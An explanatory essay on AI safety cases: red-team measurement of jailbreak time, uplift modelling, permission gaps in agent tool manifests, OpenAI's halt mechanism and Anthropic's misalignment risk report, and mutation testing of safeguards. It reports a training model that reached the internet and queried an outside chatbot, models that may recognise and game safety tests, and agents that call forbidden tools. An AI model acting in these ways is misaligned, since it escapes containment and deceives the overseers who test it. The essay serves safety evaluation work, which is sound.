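People can write a safety case without questioning its argument. The best-known example comes from the Nimrod Review (2009), in which the British lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors and officials had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod in the preceding years. Haddon-Cave found that they had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. They therefore missed their best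 chance to find decades-old design faults.

In 2017, the safety researchers Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander named this problem, calling a safety activity "probatively blind" if it gives people confidence out of proportion to what it reveals about actual safety.

Probability theory shows why such an activity is worth so little. Suppose a manager is 80% sure that a system is safe and commissions a review. If the reviewers would approve 99% of safe systems and 97% of unsafe ones, their approval should barely affect the manager's confidence:

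P(safe given approval) = (0.80 × 0.99) / (0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.97) ≈ 0.803

Suppose the manager instead commissions a test that 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones would pass. A pass would raise the manager's confidence that the system is safe from 80% to 95%. In both calculations, the change in confidence depends on how much less likely an unsafe system is than a safe one to get a good result, not on the length of the report.

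A developer can avoid overlooking evidence against the safety case by deciding before a test which result would stop the launch. If nobody can name such a result, the test isn't evidence for the safety case, although it may still help engineers find faults.

### A safety case against misuse

The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, recommends five steps to developers who rely on safeguards against misuse:

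1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against whom and under what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards. Some prevent harmful behaviour by the system, some keep dangerous people from getting access, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, and have outsiders collect or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new attacks can defeat safeguards that once worked.
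5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements.

These steps don't establish how strong a safeguard has to be. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the main difficulty for developers as knowing which measure of a safeguard's strength to use and what value of it corresponds to a given level of risk.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through one possible answer, using a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here has little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer trains the assistant to refuse, checks users' identities, runs guards that screen both requests and answers, and bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests.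 It also updates the safeguards every 24 hours and pays people who report jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to give help it should refuse.

The developer's main claim is that the assistant does not add more than a set amount of expected harm, T. Three narrower claims support it: that the assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one known pathway, that the safeguards and the developer's procedures keep that risk below T, and that the safeguards will stay in place.

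To test the safeguards, experts write a set of requests that a person following the harmful pathway would need to make. A red team, a group of people who attack a system to test it, then tries to get the assistant to fulfil those requests. The developer plots how many requests each red teamer has got the assistant to fulfil after each hour of effort, then combines these curves into one estimate of how long it takes to get round the safeguards.

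Much depends on what counts as fulfilling a request. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an answer from the assistant without safeguards. Other researchers often define success less carefully. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, of which 66 reported an attack success rate. Of the papers reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and another 18 left the definition to the AI model that did the grading. In 14 papers, the researchers searched for typical refusal phrases, which can count a useless answer as a successful attack.

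Even careful grading assesses only the text of an answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a small experiment with three freely available models, warns against treating a low score as a guarantee of safety or a high score as evidence that harm has occurred. A red team's success therefore shows that a safeguard has a gap, but not how much harm would follow.

The developer handles account bans separately, because a red team that kept losing its accounts would have little time to test anything else. The developer tells red teamers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty to their score. A second red team measures how large that penalty should be.

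Several choices in the procedure make the safeguards look weaker than they probably are, so the estimate of risk should be too high rather than too low. Clymer and colleagues call these choices conservative. Red teamers may start with the easiest requests, whereas a real novice would need particular answers in a particular order. The developer also hires people with proven skills, pays them a bonus for success, and excludes anyone who owns shares in the company.

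### From time lost to harm prevented

Clymer and colleagues use an "uplift model" to connect the red team's result, which is a number of hours, to the developer's claim about harm. The model assumes that the safeguards reduce harm by slowing attempts, so that more people give up before they succeed.

The calculation starts with the expected harm per year in a given situation:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

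Here, a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend on an attempt, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries.

The developer estimates p(t) for a world without the assistant and for a world with an unguarded assistant. It derives the curve for the guarded assistant from the red team's result:

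p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

In this equation, r is the number of requests that a novice has made, Q is the number of requests made per unit of time with an unguarded assistant, and E(r) is the additional time needed to get round the safeguards for those r requests. The novice makes the same progress as before but reaches each point later. The model's output is the harm that the guarded assistant adds to what would have happened anyway:

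uplift = R_guarded − R_none

For example, suppose people make 100 attempts a year, and getting round the safeguards doubles the time they need, so 20 weeks with the guarded assistant achieve as much as 10 weeks with an unguarded one. Suppose also that nobody can succeed with 5 weeks of unguarded help.

| Time a person will spend | Attempts a year | Chance of success without the assistant | With the unguarded assistant | With the guarded assistant |
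|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 70 | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 20 weeks | 25 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 40 weeks | 5 | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| **Expected successes a year** | | **0.075** | **0.94** | **0.15** |

The unguarded assistant would add 0.865 successful attacks a year to the baseline of 0.075. With the safeguards, it would add 0.075, or about one every 13 years. If each successful attack causes $100 million of damage, the safeguards reduce the uplift from $86.5 million to $7.5 million a year. A developer that had set T at $10 million could release the assistant with its safeguards but not without them.

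This calculation does not use the 92% block rates and 99% refusal rates that developers often report. A guard that blocks 99% of requests may add little protection if a novice can quickly find the 1% that get through, and one with a lower block rate may protect well if each new attempt takes days.

### The weakest inputs

The red team measures only one part of the model. Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage from a success and people's patience, and there may be little data on any of them. The results are sensitive to all three. The uplift is proportional to the number of attempts and to the damage, so if the damage is ten times as large as expected, the uplift is too.

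The risk also depends, less obviously, on how patient attackers are. Suppose that 10 people in the example, rather than 5, are willing to spend 40 weeks, while the number who give up after 10 weeks falls from 70 to 65. With the same safeguards and red-team results, the uplift rises from 0.075 to 0.125 attacks a year, or $12.5 million of damage, which exceeds the $10 million limit.

In the full safety case, "expert assessment" is the only evidence for several essential claims: that the test requests are representative, that the model's assumptions are conservative and that its numbers are cautious. The experts may well be right, but a developer who chooses them and knows which answer would allow a release could easily produce the kind of safety case that the Nimrod Review criticised.

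Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and say that some are false. They believe developers can make them all conservative. For example, the model assumes a fixed number of attempts, although a capable assistant might encourage more people to try. A developer could allow for this by assuming a higher number.

The model assumes that novices keep using the assistant in the same way however much the safeguards slow them down, and choosing a cautious number is not enough to correct for this. If the safeguards are strong enough, a novice in the model does worse with the assistant than without it, and the model counts the difference as harm prevented. A real novice would probably give up on the assistant and use other sources. The false benefit could hide real uplift among more patient people. A developer can correct this by never letting the modelled success rate with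 the safeguarded assistant fall below the rate without any assistant.

Safeguards may also stop working after release. If somebody published a jailbreak that cut the additional time to almost zero, the expected number of attacks in the example would eventually rise from 0.15 to 0.94 a year. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep working after release, with access to any methods that circulate online. The developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month of a warning.

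The paper tests whether responding within a month is fast enough by simulating many deployments in which all the safeguards suddenly fail. With its example numbers, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, because people need time to turn better help into a successful attack. This reasoning works only for slow attacks. If a few answers were enough to cause serious harm within days, a response after a month would be too late. The paper leaves such threats as an open problem.

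The safety case also claims that the assistant behaves in tests as it does in real use. The 2025 paper supports this partly by stating that models do not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. This evidence can go out of date with each new model. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list, among its limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) states that test conditions will never perfectly match real use, and recommends starting with limited, monitored access.

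Clymer and colleagues describe theirs as a toy model with highly uncertain numbers but argue that an uncertain model is usually better than none. The example supports them to some extent. Without a model, two people who disagree about whether the safeguards are strong have little to check. With one, they can find that they disagree about how many people would persist for 40 weeks. But the final figure is only as reliable as that guess, so a developer should report the range of results that reasonable inputs produce. If the limit lies inside that range, the model has not shown that the risk is acceptable.

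If developers choose a pessimistic number at every step, they may delay a useful product over a false alarm, and people may learn to ignore the model. Developers can also reduce harm without blocking requests. Hospitals, software companies and governments can prepare for attacks so that a successful one does less damage, which would lower D or p(t).

### One gap among many correct rules

The uplift model treats the safeguards as one obstacle that takes a certain time to overcome. Many AI agents instead rely on a long list of separate rules, and an attacker needs only one faulty rule. Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, calculates how quickly this becomes a problem.

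The study concerns agents that use many software tools, such as databases and email programs. Each tool has a manifest, a file that lists what the tool may read and where its output may go. Enforcement software blocks any action that the manifests do not permit. If the manifest for a payroll database wrongly allows its contents to leave the company, the software will not block the transfer.

Suppose an agent has S sources of confidential data, and each source has a wrong rule with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that a given rule is right is 1 − p. The chance that all S rules are right is (1 − p) multiplied by itself S times, so:

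P(at least one gap) = 1 − (1 − p)^S

Karunanithi tested this by generating 2,000 sets of tools for each size, with an 8% error rate, and trying to send data out from every confidential source.

| Tools | Confidential sources (S) | Attacks blocked | Sets with a gap, by the formula | Sets with a gap, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 92% | 22.1% | 21.8% |
| 50 | 15 | 92% | 71.4% | 71.0% |
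| 200 | 60 | 92% | 99.3% | 99.4% |

The block rate is the same in every row, but almost every large set has a gap. The measured results match the formula because the enforcement software didn't correct wrong rules. A second enforcement program made the same decision as the first on all 488,400 test paths that Karunanithi compared.

The same formula gives the highest error rate a developer can tolerate. To keep the chance of a gap no higher than ε, p must be at most 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/S), which is roughly ε/S. With 60 sources and a 5% limit, no more than about 1 rule in 1,200 may be wrong, so a block rate of 92%, or even 99%, is far too low.

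Errors in practice tend to cluster, which weakens this result. Karunanithi had 15 AI models write rules for 19 sensitive sources and found that a model that was too permissive about one source was often too permissive about others. With this much clustering, a set of 200 tools behaves as if it contained about five independent decisions rather than 60, and the share of sets with a gap falls from 99% to 35%. But the sets that do have gaps have more of them, about 14 on average instead of 5. The estimate relies on only 15 models, several of them small, and assumes that rarer errors would cluster in the same way.

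The study includes a test on 114 real tools, for which experts had written the correct rules. The rules the models wrote blocked 89% of attacks, but 9 of the 15 models left at least one gap. Better instructions can help a great deal. In the earlier exercise, the three most advanced models gave too much permission in 27 of 57 decisions when they saw only a description of each tool, but made no such mistake when they also saw the organisation's policy.

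Karunanithi distinguishes a gap from a leak. The study did not estimate how often an agent would use an open path, whether an attacker would find it, or whether another safeguard would stop the data, so the 99% is not a probability of harm. But it is a good reason to reject the argument that a system is safe because it blocks 92% of attacks, especially when attackers can look for the path that remains open. A developer could still build a safety case by correcting the rules or showing that the gaps are hard to reach.

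### OpenAI's 35-second halt

AI companies now publish some of the reasoning behind their safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company tries to limit harm from its most advanced models during training, internal use and public release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes one of the safeguards in detail, a central system of the same name that tracks the models running on the company's research computers and stops their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

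This is a measure of activation. It is a useful one, because a slow halt would give a model more time to do damage. But the 35 seconds begin only when somebody, or an automatic monitor, decides to stop the model. The total time at risk is:

time at risk = time to detect + time to decide + time to halt

The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that in September 2026 a model in training reached the internet because of a configuration error and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert 3 minutes later. Staff stopped the job two and a half hours after that. Thirty-five seconds is about 0.4% of two and a half hours, so a faster halt would have made little difference unless staff had also decided sooner.

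OpenAI's current design deals with part of this delay. When the monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, it alerts the security team and stops the job automatically. The 35-second figure does not show how long detection takes.

The halt may also leave some effects in place. Stopping a model's output prevents further instructions, but it does not recall a message or restore a deleted file. More agents can also take more actions during the halt. OpenAI mentions a research project in which 10,000 agents worked together on a mathematical problem. If each took one action every ten seconds, they would take 35,000 actions before the halt was complete.

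OpenAI's argument depends on several layers of protection, and the company does not present the halt as proof that no harm will occur. The layers are training models to behave as intended, containing them, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring what they do. If one layer fails, another should prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not believe training alone can yet make a model behave reliably. This division is sensible if no single cause can defeat several layers at once.

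The halt's design also avoids some common failures. It works through the computers that run the models, so it does not depend on each researcher remembering to add a stop function. If Control Room breaks down, the models' output stops. OpenAI uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the containment, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the company investigates any breached safeguard whether or not harm followed. These investigations can reveal a broken safeguard that an outcome check would miss.

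Before a model moves from one stage to the next, OpenAI requires a review of the model and its safeguards. It may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is too weak. The company does not claim to have complete safety cases yet. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

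### When limited capability keeps the risk low

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues for low risk in a different way. Its argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend, is divided into eight claims. Some concern the models, for example that they are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected. Others concern safeguards and are more modest. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that the company would prevent a catastrophe.

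Separating these claims shows how much of the conclusion depends on the safeguards. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe. If it is capable, there is a 10% chance that it would try, and if it tries, a 50% chance that the safeguards fail. The risk is 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.50, or 0.05%, which is low even though the safeguards work only half the time. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable and nothing else changes, the risk is 2.5%.

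METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed this part of the report and agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

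Anthropic and METR reached similar conclusions about the level of risk but disagreed about how well the evidence supported them. Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed the argument without testing the safeguards themselves. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion during that process.

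A safety case is also limited by which threats it covers. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside explanation of the report, Anthropic considers three threats: misalignment, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Even if the argument about these three is sound, a model could still cause harm in other ways.

Limited capability is a legitimate reason to accept a risk. If a model cannot carry out an attack, the developer does not need a perfect guard against it. But this reason applies to a particular model at a particular time, and it does not show that the safeguards would stop a more capable one. METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered a separate threat, automated research and development, and the reviewers had much more access to Anthropic's private data.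 They again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

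## Mutation testing: breaking a safeguard to see whether the tests notice

A passed test is strong evidence of safety only if an unsafe system would probably have failed it. Developers can check this by making unsafe systems on purpose. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, plants one small fault in each, and runs the program's tests on every copy. If at least one test fails on a faulty copy, or "mutant", the tests have detected the fault, and programmers say the mutant was "killed". If every test passes, the tests would also miss that fault in the real program.

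### A payment limit that blocks and still pays

Suppose a company lets a program pay invoices of up to $1,000. The program should refuse larger payments and alert the staff. In the programming language Python, this safeguard takes a few lines:

```python
LIMIT = 1000

def pay(ledger, block, payee, amount):
    if amount > LIMIT:
        block(payee, amount)
        return
    ledger.append((payee, amount))
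```

The ledger is the list of payments made, and `block` is a function that logs the refusal and alerts the staff. A programmer writes two tests, each of which tries to pay $5,000:

```python
def test_calls_block():
    ledger, block = [], Mock()
    pay(ledger, block, "Acme", 5000)
    block.assert_called_once()

def test_leaves_ledger_unchanged():
    ledger, block = [], Mock()
    pay(ledger, block, "Acme", 5000)
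    assert ledger == []
```

`Mock()` creates a stand-in for `block` that only remembers whether the program called it. Both tests pass on the original program.

Now delete the word `return`. The program still calls `block`, but then continues to the last line and pays anyway. The staff receive an alert about a blocked payment, and Acme receives $5,000. The test of `block` passes, while the test of the ledger fails. Other faults give different results:

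| Planted fault | Test of `block` | Test of the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Delete `return`, so the program logs a block and still pays | Passes | Fails |
| Delete the call to `block`, so the program refuses but alerts nobody | Fails | Passes |
| Delete everything inside `pay`, so the program does nothing | Fails | Passes |
| Change `>` to `>=`, so the program also refuses exactly $1,000 | Passes | Passes |

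The ledger test passes on the empty function because a program that does nothing never overpays anyone. Neither test detects the change to `>=`, because $5,000 is over the limit under either rule. The programmer could detect both faults with a third test that pays exactly $1,000 and checks that the payment appears in the ledger.

### Checking the call and checking the ledger

Checking whether the program called `block` is interaction testing, which examines how one part of a program uses another. Checking the ledger is state testing, which examines what the program left behind. For a safeguard, an interaction test is usually an activation check, and a state test is an outcome check for any harm that would show up inside the test.

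State testing is better suited when the aim is to prevent a particular harm. The company cares whether $5,000 left its account, and the ledger test stays valid if a programmer renames `block` or rewrites the function. An interaction test could fail after either change even though the limit still worked. It also relies on a stand-in for `block` that always works, whereas the real `block` might crash.

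Interaction testing helps when there is no state to inspect, or when a fault leaves the state unchanged. A test can't easily check whether the alert reached an employee's phone, but it can check that the program tried to send it. Or suppose the bank refuses payments over $1,000. If the program's own limit breaks, the bank still stops these payments, so a test that checks only the balance passes. A failure in the test of `block` may then be the only sign that the company has lost one of its two layers of protection.

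A careful programmer would use both kinds of test but would not accept the interaction test alone as evidence that the money is safe. For an AI agent, state testing means inspecting the state of the environment.

A report of success can be as misleading as a call to `block`. In *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested software designed to pass an AI agent's requests to outside suppliers, such as payment services, and handle any failures. They used scripted requests and simulated suppliers, with no AI model. They kept a record of what the suppliers actually did, separate from the software's own log.

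In 60 runs, Waghmare and Sufi stopped the software partway through a request and restarted it with a different preferred supplier. All 60 runs ended with a report of success, but in 25 the action had happened twice. In 20 of those, the software had kept its records only in memory, so the restart erased the record that the first supplier had acted, and the software sent the request to another one. In the other five, it sent the request again to the original supplier, which did not check for repeats. There were no duplicates when the software saved its records to disk and the supplier checked for repeats. Because Waghmare and Sufi chose the failures, 25 out of 60 is not an estimate of how often duplicates happen in practice.

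Preventing duplicates can delay requests. When a supplier fails to reply, the software cannot tell whether the supplier acted. In 50 runs in which the supplier had not acted, a policy of always retrying completed every request correctly, while the cautious policy completed none immediately. In 50 runs in which the supplier had acted, always retrying duplicated every action. A tester who counted only completed requests would miss these duplicates and choose always retrying.

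### From a planted fault to a failed test

A test can run a faulty line of code and still pass. For a test to detect a fault, it must run the faulty code, the fault must make the program's state wrong, the error must spread to somewhere a test could observe it, and the oracle must detect the error. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) credits the first three conditions to the computer scientist Jeffrey Voas.

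The chain can break at any point in the payment program:

- **The test never reaches the fault.** A test that pays $200 skips the lines that handle large payments, so it cannot reveal that `return` is missing.
- **The state stays correct.** A test that pays $5,000 runs the comparison with `>=` but gets the same answer as with `>`.
- **The error does not spread.** If a nightly routine reverses payments over the limit, a test that reads the ledger the next morning finds nothing wrong.
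- **The oracle does not notice.** The program has paid $5,000, but the test checks only whether it called `block`.

The probability that a test detects a fault is therefore a product:

P(detected) = P(reached) × P(state wrong given reached) × P(spreads given state wrong) × P(noticed given spread)

If the four probabilities are 90%, 60%, 70% and 50%, the test has about a 19% chance of detecting the fault, even though it has a 90% chance of running the faulty code.

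### Mutation scores and equivalent mutants

The mutation score summarises how many planted faults a set of tests detects:

mutation score = detected mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

In the payment example, the test of `block` detects two of the four mutants (a score of 50%), the ledger test detects one (25%), and together they detect three (75%). The ledger test has the lowest score, but it is the only one that detects the fault that loses money. The score counts every fault equally, so anyone worried about a particular harm also needs to see which mutants survived.

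An equivalent mutant has different code from the original but always behaves the same way. If all payments are in whole dollars, for example, no test can detect a change from `amount > 1000` to `amount >= 1001`. Testers leave equivalent mutants out of the score because their survival doesn't reveal a gap in the tests.

Equivalent mutants are hard to recognise because no procedure can decide, for every program and every change, whether the changed version always behaves like the original. Testers must either examine the surviving mutants by hand, which is slow and prone to error, or make an assumption about them. If they wrongly treat a detectable fault as equivalent, the score rises and they miss the gap in the tests.

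### What coverage leaves out

Many programmers judge tests by coverage instead, the share of a program that the tests run. Statement coverage counts the lines run, and decision coverage counts the branches taken at each choice. Coverage is quick to measure, and low coverage is a clear warning, because a test cannot find a fault in code it never runs. But coverage measures only whether a test reached the code, so a test that paid $5,000 and checked nothing would have the same coverage as the ledger test.

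Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, measured how well the coverage of a set of tests predicts the share of mutants it detects. They made 31,000 sets of between 3 and 3,000 tests by drawing at random from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs.

Coverage correlated with detection partly because larger sets of tests both cover more code and detect more mutants. For Joda Time, a date-and-time library, the correlation across sets of all sizes was between 0.80 and 0.85, on a scale where 1 means that ranking the sets by coverage also ranks them perfectly by detection. Among sets of equal size, it fell to almost zero. For Apache POI, a library that handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size of the set. Stricter kinds of coverage made little difference. Inozemtseva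 and Holmes concluded that coverage helps find neglected code but is a poor target for quality.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), who included Holmes, later criticised this method in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. They point out that developers add tests to check new features or reach untested code, rather than drawing a fixed number at random, so coverage and the number of tests rise together. Holding one constant inevitably weakens the other's correlation with fault detection, but does not show which of them is responsible.

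Chen and colleagues instead simulated a developer choosing tests deliberately. For each of 231 real faults in Java programs, they added tests one at a time, keeping a test only if it covered new code or, in a separate series, detected a new mutant. Both methods found more faults than the same number of random tests. Until the tests had covered all the code they could, choosing by coverage worked at least as well as choosing by mutants. After that, coverage could not help choose more tests, but developers could still find useful ones by targeting undetected mutants. Using coverage first and mutants afterwards gave the best results.

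The two studies are compatible if coverage helps testers decide what to test next but is weak evidence that they have tested enough. When Chen and colleagues removed every test that added no coverage, the test sets lost much of their ability to detect the real faults. Most sets kept that ability when they instead removed tests that detected no additional mutants.

An extreme kind of mutant can reveal when tests run code but check little of what it does. Researchers delete everything inside a method (a named piece of code such as `pay`) and see whether any test fails. If tests run the method but none fails, the method is "pseudo-tested". With only the ledger test, `pay` would be pseudo-tested. Rainer Niedermayr and colleagues introduced the term in 2016 and found such methods even in projects with high coverage. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues repeated the work on more than 28,000 methods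 in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (2018) and found pseudo-tested methods in every project.

They also studied 101 of these methods by hand and judged that developers would not think most of them worth testing better. That may be reasonable for a method that tidies log text. But a safeguard should have a test that fails if someone deletes it, even if the safeguard rarely runs.

### How well mutants represent real faults

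A mutation score is itself a proxy for how well the tests detect faults that programmers really make. In *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) examined this proxy using 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five programs totalling 321,000 lines of code. Tests that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after the researchers accounted for coverage.

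In 2018, Mike Papadakis and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They drew random sets of tests, as Inozemtseva and Holmes had done, and found only a weak correlation between mutants and real faults among sets of equal size. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this to the statistics. A set of tests either detects a given real fault or does not, and a correlation with a yes-or-no result can't reach 1. If the mutation scores follow a normal distribution, its highest possible value is:

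r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p))

Here p is the share of test sets that detect the fault, and z is the value below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies. The maximum is about 0.8 when half the sets detect the fault, and 0.58 when 90% do, because few failures are then left for the mutation score to predict.

One fault in a JavaScript compiler shows how easily this happens. Only 23 of 6,068 tests detect it, but a random tenth of the tests has a 91% chance of including at least one of the 23. Even a perfect relationship would then produce a correlation of just 0.56, which many researchers would call moderate. The weak correlations are therefore poor evidence that mutants are useless.

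Most mutants do not closely resemble known faults. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compares 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults by how many tests fail and why, and finds that about 10% of the mutants were strongly linked to a real fault. A mutation score of 90% therefore does not mean that the tests would detect 90% of real faults. The score is better for comparing two sets of tests, and the list of surviving mutants is often more useful than the score.

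### Planting faults in teams of AI agents

The same method can test the rules that restrict what AI agents may do. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, applied it to ten workflows where several agents share a task. In an airline's customer-service workflow, for example, one agent receives each request and hands it to an agent that answers common questions or an agent that changes seats. The question-answering agent may look up answers but must not change seats, and the software blocks the attempt if it tries.

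Each workflow has a file that lists its agents, tools, permissions and handoffs. Kahani and Bagherzadeh defined 14 kinds of small change to this file or to the way the workflow runs. The changes include removing or redirecting a handoff, giving an agent the wrong tool, making a tool return errors, changing what an agent may do, and deleting or swapping agents' instructions. Kahani and Bagherzadeh produced 1,873 mutants this way and ran 1,084 of them to limit the cost. They used gpt-4.1-mini, an older and relatively small OpenAI model, for every agent.

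An AI model may behave differently each time it receives the same request, so a difference between two runs does not prove that a fault caused it. Kahani and Bagherzadeh therefore ran each test three times on each version of a workflow. They counted a mutant as detected only if at least two of its three runs differed from the original's usual behaviour, using three criteria:

- **Coordination:** the agents used different tools, made different handoffs or triggered different restrictions.
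- **Outcome:** an agent refused or failed at a task that it had previously completed, or the order of steps changed.
- **Safety:** an agent successfully used a tool that the original workflow forbade it to use.

The study compared four sets of tests. The "developer" set covers agents within two handoffs of the start and the tools those agents may use. The random set contains a tenth of all possible tests. The task-success set has tests for reaching each agent and using one of its tools, much like a benchmark of completed tasks. The full set has a test for every agent, permission and handoff, plus attempts to make agents break each of the 248 restrictions.

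| Tests | Coordination (983 mutants) | Outcome (1,010 mutants) | Safety (177 mutants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| Task-success | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| Random | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 |
| Full | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The three ordinary sets missed between 78 and 106 of the 177 mutants in which an agent could do something forbidden. Their tests mostly covered permitted tasks, which the agents still did correctly. For example, a question-answering agent that has wrongly been given the ability to change seats still answers a baggage question correctly. Detecting the fault reliably requires asking that agent to change a seat and checking whether it succeeds.

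A well-behaved model makes this problem worse. Ordinary tests detected some missing restrictions only because an agent happened to use a forbidden tool without being asked. Kahani and Bagherzadeh note that if the model never did so, the ordinary tests would detect none of the 177. The workflow would look safe until a different model, or the same model given a more persuasive request, tried to use the tool.

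Of all the faults, ordinary tests detected the removal of a restriction least often, with scores between 0.19 and 0.28 on the outcome criterion. None of these mutants led to a forbidden action. In this experiment, removing a restriction deletes the rule that forbids a tool but does not add permission to use it, so the agent still can't call the tool. Kahani and Bagherzadeh sometimes describe the change as giving the agent a new capability, which contradicts their definition.

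In the harmful fault, a developer instead moves a tool from the forbidden list to the permitted list. Of the 126 mutants of this kind, 116 led to a forbidden call in at least one test. The other 61 safety mutants redirected an agent's permission from the right tool to a forbidden one. These are the same sort of mistake as the wrong permission rules Karunanithi studied.

The full set could not score below 1.000, because Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted only mutants that at least one of its tests could detect. The three ordinary sets are simple imitations of common practice, not tests written by real developers, and the exact scores could change with another model. The general finding is still convincing because it follows from what the agents have to do in the tests, so a developer who wants to know whether a restriction works needs to test it by trying to break it.

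### Oracles that take their answers from the program

Even a test that tries to break a rule may still pass when the rule itself is wrong. Suppose a payment program's limit should be $1,000, and a test reads `LIMIT` from the program, tries to pay one dollar more, and checks that the ledger is unchanged. If someone accidentally raises `LIMIT` to $100,000, the test tries to pay $100,001, the program blocks the payment, and the test passes. A test with $1,001 written into it would fail, because the program would now allow that payment.

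Canedo found this kind of self-referring oracle in an air traffic control simulator. The simulator had 12 sets of tests that generated thousands of random flights and checked that certain rules always held. Canedo planted 366 faults in four parts of the program. The generated tests detected only three faults that the older, hand-written tests missed, while the hand-written tests detected 64 that the generated ones missed.

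One of the tests concerned holding patterns, the racetrack-shaped loops that aircraft fly while they wait to land. The width of the loop should be about twice the aircraft's turning radius, and the test allowed a difference of 6% either way:

0.94 ≤ m/e ≤ 1.06

Here m is the width that the aircraft flew and e is the expected width. To find e, the test called the simulator's own function for the turning radius and gave it the aircraft's actual speed. One planted fault made aircraft fly at 200 knots instead of 230. The turning radius depends on the square of the speed, so the loop shrank to (200/230)², or about 76%, of its proper width. But the expected width shrank by the same factor, k:

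(k × m) / (k × e) = m/e

The test passed because the fault cancelled out, leaving the ratio unchanged. It would have passed however many flights it generated. During one month, these tests had passed after all 29 changes to the core of the simulator.

Canedo repaired the test by calculating the expected width from published flight rules and constants stored elsewhere. The repair added no new checks and did not change the simulator. Canedo then tested the explanation in reverse by making a sound test self-referring. That test checked a timer that keeps an approach available to an aircraft for four seconds after the aircraft briefly stops qualifying. It had measured the time independently, and Canedo changed it to read the program's own timer.

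Another experiment involved a low-altitude warning. Canedo repaired the test the same way in both cases but planted faults in different places.

| Change to the test | Faults detected before | Faults detected after |
|---|---|---|
| Holding pattern: take the expected width from published rules | 12 of 46 | 21 of 46 |
| Approach timer: read the time from the program | 18 of 19 | 14 of 19 |
| Altitude warning: stop using the program's vertical speed, with faults only in the warning code | 21 of 57 | 21 of 57 |
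| The same repair, with faults also in the code that calculates vertical speed | 39 of 121 | 42 of 121 |

The altitude warning shows that an oracle is self-referring only in relation to particular code. The oracle read the vertical speed from the program, which was harmless when the faults were in the warning but hid three faults in the code that produced the speed.

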